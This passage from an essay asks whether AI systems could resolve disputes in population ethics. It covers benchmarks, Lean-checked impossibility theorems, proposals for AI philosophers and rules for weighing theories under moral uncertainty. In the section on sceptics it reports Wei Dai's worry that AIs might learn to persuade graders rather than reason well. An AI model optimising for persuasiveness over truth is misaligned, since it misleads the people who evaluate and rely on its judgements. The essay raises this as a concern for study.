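| ACCoRD | Give probabilities and preferences that are logically consistent | 567 | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | Answer questions about decisions that involve copies or predictions of oneself | 407 | 20% | About 100 |

The index has a ceiling of about 91, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the best score in August, 73.6. The other two tests can contribute at most 40 points, so Opus 5 must have scored at least 56 on LMCA, and probably more, since every model was well below perfect on ACCoRD. Index scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and the developers loosely estimate that LMCA will begin to reach its ceiling around August 2027.

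DTBench's 407 scored questions have objectively correct answers, according to Epoch AI, and random guessing would get 40% of them right. The best model, Claude Fable 5, gets 98%. So models can answer nearly all of these questions correctly, in a subject as abstract as population ethics, while their ratings of arguments still differ from the experts' by more than the experts differ from each other. The three-proof trial suggested the same gap, though answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than finding new theorems.

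LMCA has limits as a measure of philosophical judgement. It has 2,140 ratings for 1,461 objections, so more than half of the objections have only one rater, who is nearly always Emery Cooper. A high score therefore means mainly that a model judges arguments as she does. The developers partly addressed this by checking her ratings against those of other experts and revising some after discussion. In their paper on an earlier, smaller version, they also warned that a model could score well by recognising style, since the objections that the researchers wrote at length were almost always strong and those written by models were often weak.

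The benchmark also doesn't test the step that an impossibility theorem leaves open. It rewards a model for recognising that an objection to the total view is good, but not for deciding whether that objection outweighs a good objection to the critical-level view.

### Philosophers as judges

*A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg 2026) reports a three-year study in which Yibo Meng and colleagues interviewed 16 philosophy scholars about generative AI. The scholars first resisted AI, then used it as a tool, and finally argued on principle that real philosophy needs understanding, embodiment and responsibility, which AI lacks. But when they rated anonymous philosophical responses, they credited the AI-written ones with the kind of originality usually associated with human work. The sample is too small to establish much, and an original answer can still be wrong, but the result suggests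 that philosophers' general statements about what AI can do are a poor guide to how they would rate its work.

The first AI Philosophy Competition should provide a better test. It accepts essays on any philosophical topic that are mainly the work of AI, though some human guidance is allowed. Entrants could submit up to three essays by 31 October 2026, each with a report on how they produced it. The twelve judges announced so far include Hilary Greaves and David Chalmers, and Elliott Thornley is one of the two organisers, so an entry about impossibility theorems would have expert readers. The prizes are $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000 for the best essays, with another $5,000 for creative methods. The results are due at the end of January 2027. The judges will be comparing AI essays with each other, so we will have to rely on their comments to learn how the best ones compare with good human work.

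### Has AI solved a philosophical problem?

David Strohmaier, who works on both philosophy and AI at Cambridge, wrote in *AI for Philosophy* on 8 October 2026 that there were so far no well-documented instances of AI systems solving philosophical problems (Strohmaier 2026). He thinks, however, that existing models could already formalise published theories and search for counterexamples on a large scale. He counts decision theory and formal epistemology among the most promising areas, because a proof or a counterexample there can be verified.

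Whether his remark is true depends partly on what counts as a philosophical problem. A day earlier, Justin Weinberg had listed some that are solvable in principle, such as whether a principle is compatible with a judgement, whether an argument is valid, and what a belief implies. Every impossibility theorem answers a question of the first kind. By that standard, a program had already solved a small philosophical problem in 2011, when it showed that the four conditions of Bossert and his co-authors were incompatible. But the program was a conventional solver, people had supplied the conditions, and the problem was about ranking sets of prizes. No AI system has yet had even a comparable small success in population ethics.

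More recently, Laas reports in *Filosoofia automatiseerimisest*, an Estonian radio commentary, Louis Vervoort's view that language models are already very good at mapping existing answers to a philosophical question and will do more and more of the work of building coherent theories from them. The most concrete project is Pensatura, a system that Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are developing. Clay (2026) describes it in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, a post of 2 November.

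Pensatura coordinates many AI tasks that look up sources, develop arguments and examine objections. It stores each argument with its premises and a separate claim about how they support the conclusion, and that claim can have its own objections. Later inquiries can build on or challenge earlier ones. The working prototype uses the proof checker Lean to verify formalised arguments and has some machinery for assigning probabilities. It uses about two billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) a day, and Clay expects this to rise to hundreds of billions by the end of March 2027. For now it covers philosophical questions about AI research, such as how much authority a laboratory should give to a system that helped design its own evaluations.

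Clay writes that the prototype is more impressive than he ever imagined in 2019. He is judging a system he developed, and in the same post he appeals for collaborators and asks philosophers to help work out what would count as success. Weinberg, who introduced the post, doubts that philosophy is mainly about producing answers.

A system with this design could use Lean to confirm beyond reasonable doubt that five formalised conditions are inconsistent. But to say which of them is false, it would have to start with some degree of confidence in each, and its answer would depend on those starting figures, as it did for Anna and Ben.

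## Would more AI labour settle the trade-offs or only add theorems?

A proof checker can confirm that five conditions are inconsistent, but not which of them is false. A pessimist about AI labour in ethics can build a forecast on that difference:

1. A computer can check whether an impossibility proof is valid.
2. There is a huge supply of possible theorems. With twenty conditions, for example, there are 15,504 ways to choose five and ask whether any ranking meets them all.
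3. Nobody has a comparable way to check which condition we should give up.
4. Research effort, and AI effort in particular, goes mostly to work whose results people can check.
5. So more AI labour in population ethics would mainly produce more impossibility theorems.

Even AI systems that are excellent at philosophy could spend nearly all their time on proofs, so the argument doesn't assume that they are bad at it.

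### What a proof checker confirms

Computers can check proofs in this area. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) presents a Lean proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which derives expected utility from a few conditions on preferences between gambles. *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* (2026) covers harder theorems about when we can represent a preference as a sum of separate values.

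Both lead from a list of conditions to a definite kind of rule, as characterisation theorems do, so neither is an impossibility result. Even if AI effort does go to proofs, then, the ease of checking them doesn't favour impossibility proofs in particular. Positive theorems usually take more work, because someone has to construct the rule instead of only finding a contradiction, and AI labour should help most where the most work is needed.

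Lean can also confirm that a conclusion doesn't follow from a set of axioms. *Bennett's Conjecture in Lean 4* (2026) does this for Spinoza's *Ethics* with counter-models, which are small invented worlds where the axioms are true and a given proposition is false. In population ethics, rankings of populations play the same role. Maximax is an implausible theory, but it satisfies four of the five conditions in Arrhenius's 1999 theorem, which proves that those four are consistent with each other.

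Lean can't confirm that the formal conditions mean what we intended. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics* (2026) leaves readers to compare the code with the axioms in the text. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) has 36 machine-checked theorems, and its appendix warns that this number is an inventory, not a measure of strength. In July 2026 its author withdrew as evidence one of the 36, which came from a companion project on welfare.

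The translation can also settle a dispute before the proof begins:

| Choice in the formal version | What it rules out without argument |
|---|---|
| Each welfare level is an ordinary number | The claim that no finite series of slight losses leads from an excellent life to a poor one |
| A population is a list of welfare levels | Person-affecting views, which need to know who the people are |
| Each population gets one number for its value | Incomplete and non-transitive rankings |
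| Some welfare levels lie above zero | Fehige's view that no life is better than never existing |

Someone could program all four choices into Lean, prove a theorem and believe they had refuted Carlson, but formalisation doesn't require those choices. The Spinoza project leaves open what kinds of things exist and adds commitments in layers, so its author can remove one without rewriting the rest. A formal population ethics could likewise begin with an unspecified set of lives and an ordering, and add Finite Fine-Grainedness as an explicit assumption. Readers would then see which theorems depend on it. The conditions can be formalised without begging the question if whoever writes them knows which questions are in dispute.

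### How large is the supply of theorems?

Many of the 15,504 questions have uninteresting answers. If the total view meets fourteen of the twenty conditions, the 2,002 sets of five drawn from those fourteen are all consistent, and other known rankings show that many more sets are too. Geist and Endriss checked a million combinations and found only 84 theorems.

The supply of combinations to test won't run out, because researchers can invent new conditions. A twenty-first condition creates 4,845 further sets of five. But a program that can test a million combinations in a day would use very little of the available labour on a few thousand more. This weakens the claim that effort will go to the proofs. Proofs may make up most of the successes, because we can recognise a successful proof, even if most of the hours go into harder work, such as finding conditions worth combining or arguing about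 which to drop.

### Could many theorems leave one tolerable view?

Impossibility theorems can't refute a definite ranking such as the total view, but many of them together could make one condition very hard to believe.

Suppose a person is 90% sure that we should rank excellent lives above any number of barely good ones. Call this the quality condition. A theorem then shows that it is inconsistent with four other conditions, each of which the person is also 90% sure of. A second theorem shows that it is inconsistent with four entirely different conditions, and so on. If all the conditions are independent of each other, the rules of probability give these results:

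| Theorems | Confidence in the quality condition, starting from 90% | Starting from 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 97% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% |
| 3 | 27% | 80% |
| 5 | 4% | 32% |

Rejecting the quality condition avoids all five impossibility results, whereas keeping it means rejecting at least five other conditions. One theorem can lead two reasonable people to disagree, as it did Anna and Ben, but a series like this one would lead them to agree again.

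The actual theorems differ from this because, although Arrhenius's lists all include some condition about quality, the other conditions also recur or closely resemble earlier ones. If the same four conditions appear each time, the second theorem adds nothing to the first and confidence stays at 76%. Egalitarian Dominance recurs too, though few people doubt it enough to conclude that it is the false condition. The series would have no effect on Knutsson, who already rejects one of the other conditions in each theorem.

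So it matters a great deal which theorems AI systems look for. Five theorems that share one disputed condition and otherwise rest on unrelated grounds could change more minds than ten thousand inconsistent sets built from the same twenty intuitions. The recent theorems that use only conditions about probabilities are a step toward such results, and a search program could aim for them deliberately.

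### Is there really no check on the choice?

The premise that nobody can check which condition to drop is the strongest part of the pessimist's argument. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, explains why ethics is harder than other subjects that lack quick tests. He points out that we can't yet test a forecast about 2040, but we can grade forecasts about next month and learn which methods work. Ethics never gives us results like these. We can observe which opinions philosophers come to share, but that doesn't tell us whether they are right.

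AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* similarly argues that the main obstacle to automating philosophy is the lack of a definition precise enough to tell success from failure.

Timothy Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford, gives the best reason to doubt that philosophy is special. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a post from April 2026, summarises his view that philosophy is a science, no more different from the other sciences than they are from each other, and that it advances through small contributions by thousands of people. If he is right, AI systems that can automate the sciences should be able to automate philosophy too, with many copies working on small problems at once.

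The post's author thinks Williamson is probably wrong that philosophy is just another science, and a reply to the post gives a good reason. We have partial formal accounts of good reasoning in mathematics (logic and set theory) and in science (Solomonoff induction, which weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity and its fit with the data), but nothing similar for philosophy. If philosophy were just another science, it would be hard to explain why we understand its methods so much less well.

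Ethics still has partial checks, though none comparable to the test Carlsmith describes. Philosophers have largely rejected the average view without such a test. We can also find out that an intuition rests on a misunderstanding. Some participants in Caviola and colleagues' experiment, for example, thought that a person at level zero would be extremely unhappy. The proposals below try to extend partial checks of this kind.

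### Facts that undercut an intuition

Michael Dickens predicts in *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* (Philosophical Multicore, 2026) that factual discoveries will eventually remove almost all moral disagreements. If he is right, AI labour could help ethics a great deal, since better-than-human AI should be good at finding facts.

One of his examples is personal identity. Suppose there is no deep fact making you the same person from one year to the next, only a series of connected moments of experience. Improving someone's life then replaces some future moments with others, much as creating a new person does. Dickens concludes that person-affecting views would then be false, because they depend on a difference between helping existing people and creating new ones.

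That conclusion needs the further premise that a difference with no deep metaphysical basis can't matter morally. A defender of person-affecting views can deny this premise and say that we should care about the connections between moments, however shallow they are. If lives are just series of moments, it also follows that Crisp's choice between Haydn's life and the oyster's is the same kind of choice as the one between ten billion excellent lives and Parfit's population Z. Anyone who prefers Haydn's life would then have a new reason to resist the Repugnant Conclusion.

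His other main example is scope insensitivity, our tendency to react similarly to very different numbers. Dickens believes this is why people reject the Repugnant Conclusion, and that we could prove it. The data of Caviola and colleagues fit his idea, since participants rated a population of a billion hardly more favourably than one of 100,000 at the same welfare level. But people who think only average welfare matters would also rate the two populations equally, so the ratings could reflect either a bias or a moral view. A better experiment would also test the same people on a question where everyone agrees that numbers matter, such as how many deaths a disease causes. If their reactions flattened at the same point there, that would be good evidence of a bias.

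The evidence is better on how much weight to give suffering. Dickens guesses that people put suffering first because the worst human suffering is more intense than the greatest happiness. In Caviola and colleagues' experiments, more than half, but not all, of the extra weight on suffering disappeared when the good and bad feelings were mild and equally strong.

The main weakness of the approach is that a fact that undercuts one intuition often undercuts its rivals too. If we can't trust our reactions to huge populations, we can't trust Quantity or Non-Elitism at that scale either. Dickens also lists several basic moral beliefs that he can't imagine any fact settling, and so concedes that facts alone won't complete the argument. One of these beliefs is that everyone's experiences matter equally, from which he derives the total view. The derivation is doubtful, since the average view also counts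 everybody equally.

### Theories that nobody has thought of

An AI system might also find a new theory, as researchers still do. *Eigenism* (2026) proposes valuing people partly by their connections to an existing community, counting connections of the same kind only once. Suppose 1,000 flourishing people exist and we add a million strangers with barely happy lives, who share only generic things with the community, such as biology and language. The strangers' share of these generic connections is 1,000,000 / 1,001,000, or about 0.999. With a billion strangers it is 0.999999. It can never exceed 1, so the strangers' total value has a ceiling and the Repugnant Conclusion doesn't follow.

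The ceiling applies to strangers because they lack ties, whatever their welfare, so it also limits the value of strangers with excellent lives. Unless the theory treats misery differently, it limits the badness of strangers in agony too. And since a person's value depends on which community we start from, two communities could rank the same outcomes differently. If they do, the theory avoids Arrhenius's theorems only by giving up a single ranking that everyone can use. Sakamoto's formula, which also has a ceiling, had a problem with a single life at zero welfare.

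Any theory that avoids the theorems must break one of their conditions or assumptions, but a new theory could do so in a much more acceptable way than existing theories do. In 1999, Arrhenius named maximin and complete indifference as theories that each give up one condition, but he needed them only to prove that the other conditions are consistent. Nobody has shown that they are the best theories that give up those conditions.

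AI systems could search for population theories with less objectionable implications. Much of that search is checkable, because whether a formula violates a condition is a mathematical question. People would still have to choose among the theories, but choosing between mildly objectionable implications is easier than choosing between terrible ones, so this search seems the most promising use of large amounts of AI labour in the field.

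### Positions that survive scrutiny

Strohmaier also suggests that, in parts of philosophy where no proof is available, AI systems could help establish which positions can reach a rational equilibrium by considering thousands of possible moves in a debate and trying different ways of combining the judgements in the literature. In a rational equilibrium, a person's principles and judgements about cases fit together, and further arguments no longer change them.

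*The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, a 2024 pilot study by Noichl, used language models to extract 6,059 positions from 1,025 papers on the philosophy of AI, each with a score from −1 if the paper argued against the position to 1 if it argued for it. Noichl then drew a map that placed papers with similar commitments close together. He doubted that models like those of 2024 would produce interesting philosophy themselves, and saw the map as a way for philosophers to orient themselves. The same method could estimate how many authors in population ethics accept Quality Addition, which no survey has measured.

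Reaching equilibrium may not settle the trade-offs, because there may be several equilibria. The total view is stable because its defenders know the objections and accept its consequences. The critical-level view is also stable, as is Knutsson's position that an empty world is best. Scrutiny leads people to give up positions when they hadn't noticed a conflict, and by now those people are mostly new to the subject.

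An AI system could simulate many starting points and report how many lead to each view. But the result would depend on which starting points it sampled, and nobody knows which ones it should sample. The published literature would be a poor sample if Knutsson is right about who joins the field.

### AIs that grade their successors

The blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, is more hopeful. In *Can AI do philosophy?* (July 2026), he put the odds at about 60% that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. He gave no date, and the estimate covers moral questions in general. He rates current models below philosophy PhD students and above most undergraduates.

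His main reason for optimism is that humans already know many things they can't verify, for example that stars beyond the edge of the visible universe still exist. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproduction and gave us this ability as a by-product, so deliberate training should do better. The comparison helps less with population ethics, where people agree much less than they do about the stars.

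One of his proposals is an "escalating ladder", in which human philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason. Good philosophy is easier to recognise than to produce, so this should give us AIs somewhat better than their graders. Those AIs then grade the next generation, and so on. To avoid training AIs to share their opinions, the graders reward skill and ignore the conclusion unless it is absurd.

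This rule makes the ladder fair, but it also removes the information we need to choose between theories. A brilliant defence of the total view would get the same mark as an equally brilliant defence of the critical-level view. Bentham's Bulldog raises a version of this worry, that the ideal Kantian philosopher may be no better or worse than the ideal utilitarian. He replies that enough skill might reveal which theory is true, as enough skill in biology reveals that evolution is, but biologists also have evidence such as fossils and DNA.

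Errors could also build up. If each generation of graders has a 90% chance of rewarding better reasoning rather than just more impressive prose, the chance that ten generations in a row get it right is about 35%. Fin Moorhouse, hosting Adelstein on a podcast from the research organisation Forethought, doubted that repeated self-evaluation would work as well as the plan requires.

The other proposal, which he credits to the researcher Carl Shulman, starts with subjects where answers *can* be checked. We would train several superintelligent AIs with different rules for forming beliefs. One might trust judgements about particular cases, another general principles, and a third might put more weight on simplicity. We would test them on mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask the most successful ones about ethics.

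This uses the first half of the pessimist's argument against the second, because we could use checkable results to decide whom to trust on uncheckable questions. But the checks may not test the rules that matter. Two AIs could follow the same rules, except that one gives much more weight to intuitions about people who might never exist. No theorem, experiment or forecast depends on that weight, so the two would get identical scores. Yet one might accept the Repugnant Conclusion while the other rejects it.

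Rules that do affect the scores could also mislead us. A preference for simple theories has worked well in physics, and it would favour the total view, which has the simplest formula. But using it here would assume that simplicity is a sign of truth in ethics, which is one of the things we wanted to find out. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the right method may not be enough without the right starting intuitions.

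### Philosophy as we would do it

Carlsmith describes philosophy, including ethics, as a way to extend our concepts to unfamiliar cases, and thinks there may be no uniquely right way to do that. His aim is therefore for AIs to reason in ways that humans would endorse on reflection. He distinguishes whether an AI can reason this way (capability) from whether it does (disposition). He worries more about disposition, because he expects capability to come eventually with more advanced AI.

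His suggested methods include training on the best human examples, having AIs help people evaluate arguments, and running experiments in which researchers observe where AIs end up after reflecting on their own principles.

For population ethics, this replaces an unanswerable question with a more tractable one about what a particular group of people would conclude after long and careful thought. Experiments can provide evidence about that. But Carlsmith acknowledges that different people might endorse different conclusions. After reflection, Caviola and colleagues' participants were, on average, close to indifferent about mere addition. A perfectly human-like AI might therefore reproduce our disagreement.

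The most persistent sceptic is the computer engineer Wei Dai. In January 2024, when image generators often drew hands with six fingers, he observed that philosophy has many of the same problems (*AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Wei Dai 2024). Good examples are scarce and make up a small part of the training data. But hands are easier to fix, because anyone can see when one is wrong and developers can photograph more, whereas nobody can quickly produce more good philosophy or easily tell whether a model has improved at it. AI-drawn hands soon got much better, as Wei Dai noted in a later comment and as his comparison would predict.

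One commenter asked why ordinary training on philosophical texts and human feedback wouldn't solve the problem, since people would notice a philosophically incompetent AI. Wei Dai answered that AIs might learn to be persuasive instead, and that people might not be able to defend themselves against bad arguments. In January 2026 he replied to Carlsmith's essay that human evaluations don't seem safe once a superhuman system is optimising for them, and that much of human philosophy must be wrong because people disagree so much. Both objections also apply to the ladder, because human philosophers do the grading at its first step.

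This means that if an AI told us which of Arrhenius's conditions is false, we wouldn't yet have a good way to decide whether to believe it, though it doesn't prove that AIs will be bad at ethics.

### Would agreement among AIs be evidence?

Bentham's Bulldog suggests relying on AIs where they converge. Whether this works depends on how independent they are. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for AI models that judge which of two responses is better. They treated n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ as worth this many independent ones:

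n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Their ten main judges had a correlation of about 0.21, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. At this correlation, even a million judges would be equivalent to fewer than five. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Hossain and colleagues caution that the formula measures lost information and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

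Other studies suggest the same. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, and that more accurate models had more errors in common. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

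In all of these studies, researchers had reference answers to compare with. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how many errors the judges share. Population ethics has no such set for the disputed conditions, so if ten AIs all rejected Quality Addition, we couldn't calculate how many independent opinions that represented.

Models absorb common human opinions. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), seven of eight models would divert a runaway trolley to save more people, and the models were wary, as people are, of pushing someone in front of it. These answers may reflect good moral judgement, but models that had only learned how people usually answer would give the same ones.

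A model's opinion may not be stable either. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives without holding any one of them. Agreement might then depend on the wording of the question.

Agreement among AIs would be stronger evidence if shared texts couldn't explain it. The best case would be AIs that were built with different methods, had no population ethics in their training data, and disagreed at first but agreed after reflection. Agreement on a view that few authors defend would also be more informative than agreement on a popular one. Even then, a shared flaw in how developers train models could explain the agreement. Disagreement is easier to interpret. If AIs that learned from the same texts still split between the total view and the critical-level view, more of the same labour probably won't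 settle the question.

### What would distinguish the forecasts?

The number of new theorems won't tell us which forecast is right, because both predict a lot of them. These observations would:

| What to look at | If AI labour mainly adds theorems | If it settles trade-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions in new theorems | Variations on Arrhenius's | One disputed condition, combined with new and unrelated ones |
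| Specialists' confidence in each condition | Unchanged, or further apart | Closer together, including among former opponents |
| Experiments on biases | Weaken rival intuitions equally | Weaken one much more than its rivals |
| New theories | Costs as high as the old ones | A cost that defenders of several views find milder than their own |
| AIs with different training | Keep the views they started with | Start apart and reach the same view |

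The second row is the most direct test, and it needs a baseline. Someone would have to ask specialists now how confident they are in each condition of the 2011 theorem and in its background assumptions, then ask the same people again every few years. If AI systems produced hundreds of valid theorems in the meantime and the answers barely moved, the pessimist would have been right. A narrower spread of answers would be harder to interpret, because people can also converge by following fashion or deferring to the same AI. The survey should also ask respondents which argument changed their minds and whether they had examined it themselves.

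## How can one act while the trade-off stays open?

Governments can't wait for specialists to agree on how to rank populations before making decisions that affect population size. The philosopher John Broome, whom Arrhenius and colleagues quote, thinks this is a serious problem for climate policy. He says that the loss of future people may be a large part of the harm, that we don't know what value to give it, and that "climate change will not wait while we sort ourselves out".

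### When the theories agree

The dispute matters to a decision only if the theories favour different options. Arrhenius and colleagues argue that the theories may often agree on climate policy. One of their examples is a programme that improves the education and social status of girls in developing countries. The women in the programme live better, and slower climate change and faster economic growth raise welfare in the long run. Some of the women choose to have fewer children, so fewer good lives are lived this century, which the total view counts as a loss. But because the programme reduces the threat from climate change, it is expected to add more future lives than are lost this century. Total and average welfare both rise, so the total view and the average view both favour the programme.

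The paper's claim that every plausible theory in the literature favours the programme goes a little too far. Suppose the programme changes the future from 100 billion people at level 60 to 110 billion at 60.1. On a critical-level view with a critical level of 80, the future's value falls from −2,000 billion to about −2,190 billion. A view that gives priority to suffering could also object if some of the additional people have miserable lives. The example also assumes that we know all these effects with certainty, which the paper admits social science cannot provide.

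Theories can also agree on the best option and disagree about the options below it. In another of the paper's examples, the total and average views both favour eliminating carbon emissions, but a 90% cut is only slightly worse on the average view and much worse on the total view. A politician who could give up the last 10% in exchange for a health-care law needs to know which view is right. Animals are a further exception, because when conditions change, the number of wild animals tends to change more than how well each one lives, so the total and average views may have very different implications for them.

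Some population theories agree more than their formulas suggest. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, call a ranking additive if each life contributes its own amount of value, whatever other lives exist. The total and critical-level views are additive, and the average view isn't. But they show that the average view converges with a critical-level view when the background population, which our choices don't affect, is large enough.

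For example, suppose 100 billion people have already lived, at an average level of 30. Adding a million people at level 50 raises the average by about 0.0002, and adding five million at level 35 raises it by about 0.00025. On the average view, only the number of new lives and how far they are above 30 matter, just as on a critical-level view with the level at 30. The total and average views then disagree only about whether the critical level is 0 or 30, but this still leaves them disagreeing about adding anyone at level 20.

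### Conditions for populations we could face

The other response from Arrhenius and colleagues is for cases where the theories disagree. It weakens the conditions in Arrhenius's 2000 theorem so that they apply only to populations up to some limit. The limit can be enormous. One candidate is 10⁵⁸ people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate of how many simulated human lives a superintelligence could create with the energy in the universe. Larger populations stay in the ranking, but the weakened conditions don't constrain how they are ranked.

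They then prove by example that some complete rankings meet all the weakened conditions and also avoid the original Repugnant Conclusion. The example ranking multiplies average welfare by the number of people, as the total view does, but stops counting people at 10⁵⁸. A population of 10⁵⁸ people at welfare level 100 has a value of 10⁶⁰, while a population at level 1 can't have a value above 10⁵⁸, however large it is. So some population of excellent lives is better than any number of drab ones. Beyond the limit, this ranking implies the Sadistic Conclusion, which the weakened conditions allow.

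A policymaker who finds the total view attractive but can't accept the Repugnant Conclusion could use such a ranking for every real decision. It wouldn't help anyone who rejects the total view's verdicts on smaller populations, because the ranking keeps them. The paper concedes that people may find any large sacrifice of quality for quantity repugnant, and that new impossibility theorems might hold below the limit, though it doesn't prove any. The response also doesn't help supporters of the average view, which implies the Sadistic Conclusion even among small populations.

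### Weighing theories by confidence

When a decision-maker still faces a real disagreement between theories, following whichever seems most likely is risky. Someone with only 10% confidence in their favourite theory might choose an option that they are 90% sure is much worse. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, study a different rule, which treats doubt about theories like doubt about facts. We multiply the value each theory gives an option by our confidence in that theory, add the results to get the option's expected moral value, and choose the option with the highest total.

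Suppose we have 1% confidence in the total view and 99% in the average view. N people live at level 80, and we can add m people at level 5. Total welfare would rise by 5m, and average welfare would fall by 75m / (N + m). If one point of total welfare counts the same as one point of average welfare, the expected change in value is:

0.01 × 5m − 0.99 × 75m / (N + m)

This is positive whenever N + m is greater than 1,485. Adding 1,485 people is therefore always enough for the total view to prevail, and if 1,485 people already exist, adding one is enough. The total view's 1% outweighs the average view's 99% because each new life adds 5 points to the total however many people there are, while its effect on the average shrinks as the population grows.

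Greaves and Ord show that this also happens when the other theories include versions of Theory X′ and two person-affecting views. For any confidence above zero in the total view, the rule favours adding any life worth living if the base population is large enough.

Greaves and Ord also estimate whether real populations are large enough. Suppose everyone alive today could give up 0.1% of their lifetime welfare to reduce the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. If humanity would otherwise last another million years, with seven billion people in each century, 70 trillion lives are at stake. On the total view, the reduction in risk is worth 700 million lives, and the sacrifice is equivalent to losing seven million. A person-affecting view counts only the sacrifice. If we divide our confidence between these two views, the rule recommends the sacrifice as long as we put more than 1% in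 the total view. For settling other planets, Greaves and Ord estimate a threshold of about one in 100 million.

The outcome depends on which theories are included. Greaves and Ord note that confidence in several critical-level views acts like confidence in one view with an averaged critical level. If we add 1% confidence in a critical level of 20 to the 1% in the total view, the average is 10. New lives at level 5 then count against an outcome, so the rule opposes adding them, however large the population. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, adds that asymmetric views, which give suffering extra weight, are unbounded too. If one future life in a thousand is at −100 and the rest are at 10, a view that counts only suffering gives a loss of 0.1 per life, while the total view gives a gain of about 9.9. The total loss and gain both grow in proportion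 to the population, so size no longer favours the total view over its rival.

### The exchange rate between theories

The 1,485 figure assumes that a point of average welfare and a point of total welfare are worth the same, which neither theory supports. Multiplying every value on the average view by a million would leave that view's own ranking unchanged but would change the combined ranking. With a base population of ten billion at level 80 and the same confidence as before, the number of added lives at level 5 needed for the total view to prevail is as follows.

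| Points of total welfare that equal one point of average welfare | Added lives needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 1 million | 1 |
| 100 million | about 139 billion |
| 10 billion | about 14.8 trillion |

The last rate has the best justification because, with ten billion people alive, it makes the two views agree about the value of improving an existing person's life by one level. But if we adjusted the rate to match each new population size, the total view would never prevail when we add one person at a time. Greaves and Ord's result requires a rate that stays fixed as the population grows.

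*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) shows how much such a choice can matter. Suppose someone who gives human welfare 10,000 times the weight of animal welfare begins to suspect that the two matter equally. This could mean that animals matter 10,000 times more than this person thought, or that humans matter 10,000 times less. In the first case, a little doubt makes eating chicken a serious moral risk, while in the second, it changes almost nothing. MacAskill and colleagues think that either comparison is permissible and that how much confidence to have in each is largely a moral question, so someone who weighs theories to avoid one unresolved question still has to answer another.

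A second objection is that the rule lets tiny probabilities of enormous stakes decide everything. Greaves and Ord discuss Bostrom's case of an unarmed mugger who promises any reward you name in return for your wallet. Under the rule, if you have any confidence in the promise, a large enough reward makes it right to hand over the wallet. They reply that insuring a house is also a response to an unlikely loss, and that their examples are more like insurance than like the mugging because the total view deserves at least 1% confidence. They concede that someone could reasonably see their results as a reason to reject the rule.

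Weighing theories by our confidence in them doesn't avoid the impossibility theorems either, because the combined ranking is still complete and transitive. Suppose we have 1% confidence in the total view and 99% in the average view, and measure both in the same units. The combined ranking then puts ten billion people at welfare level 100 below a trillion plus 9,802 people at level 1. Giving the average view 99% of our confidence adds fewer than ten thousand people to the number the total view alone requires for the larger population to be better.

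Someone might instead give each theory its own share of resources. Philosophical Multicore suggests this for a case in which one theory requires us to fill the universe with happy beings and another requires only that humanity survive, since a small part of the universe is enough to satisfy the second. This doesn't work for the average view, which depends on everyone's welfare at once. If 1% of people live at level 100 and 99% live at level 1, the average is still only about 2.

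### Systems that stay uncertain

Peter Eckersley argued in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) that the theorems should change how engineers design AI systems. Most machine-learning systems pursue an objective function, which gives every outcome a score and so ranks all outcomes completely. A system that allocates doctors' time, for example, makes trade-offs between how long people live, how well they live and how many children they have. Any complete ranking it uses must violate at least one of the conditions in the theorems.

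Eckersley argues that training the system on human judgements doesn't help if the result is still a complete ranking. The people supplying the judgements also have inconsistent intuitions, as participants did in experiments by Caviola and colleagues.

He proposes objectives that leave some comparisons open, and proves how much they must leave open. Parfit's paradox arises from the beliefs that A+ is at least as good as A, that B is better than A+, and that A is better than B. If a system is sure of the first two, transitivity implies that B is better than A, so it can't be undecided between A and B. To avoid a contradiction without rejecting any of the three beliefs, it has to be undecided about at least two. The same holds for a cycle of any length. The critical-range view with a range from 0 to 20 is an example, since it satisfies neither Weak Non-Sadism nor Weak Quality Addition.

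In his other version, the system gives each comparison a probability. If a proof goes round a circle of n comparisons, at least one of the conditions behind them must have a probability of at least 1/n of being violated, which is 20% for a circle of five. The same arithmetic limits a person's average confidence in five inconsistent conditions to 80%.

Neither version specifies what the system should do when it is undecided. Eckersley lists several possibilities, including doing nothing, asking a human, choosing at random and treating the options as equally good, and admits that none is ideal. Doing nothing also affects who will exist. Treating the options as equally good turns an undecided comparison into a definite claim, and the contradiction returns. Maximising expected moral value gives the system a complete ranking again. Asking a human is sensible when the stakes are high, but it hands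 the question back to people who can't answer it either.

The theorems also give less support to this design than Eckersley suggests. An incomplete ranking doesn't meet the conditions either. It only avoids asserting the opposite of what they require. His better argument, which doesn't depend on the theorems, is that specialists disagree and the public has reached no political consensus, so it would be irresponsible for engineers to build one side's answer into a powerful system.

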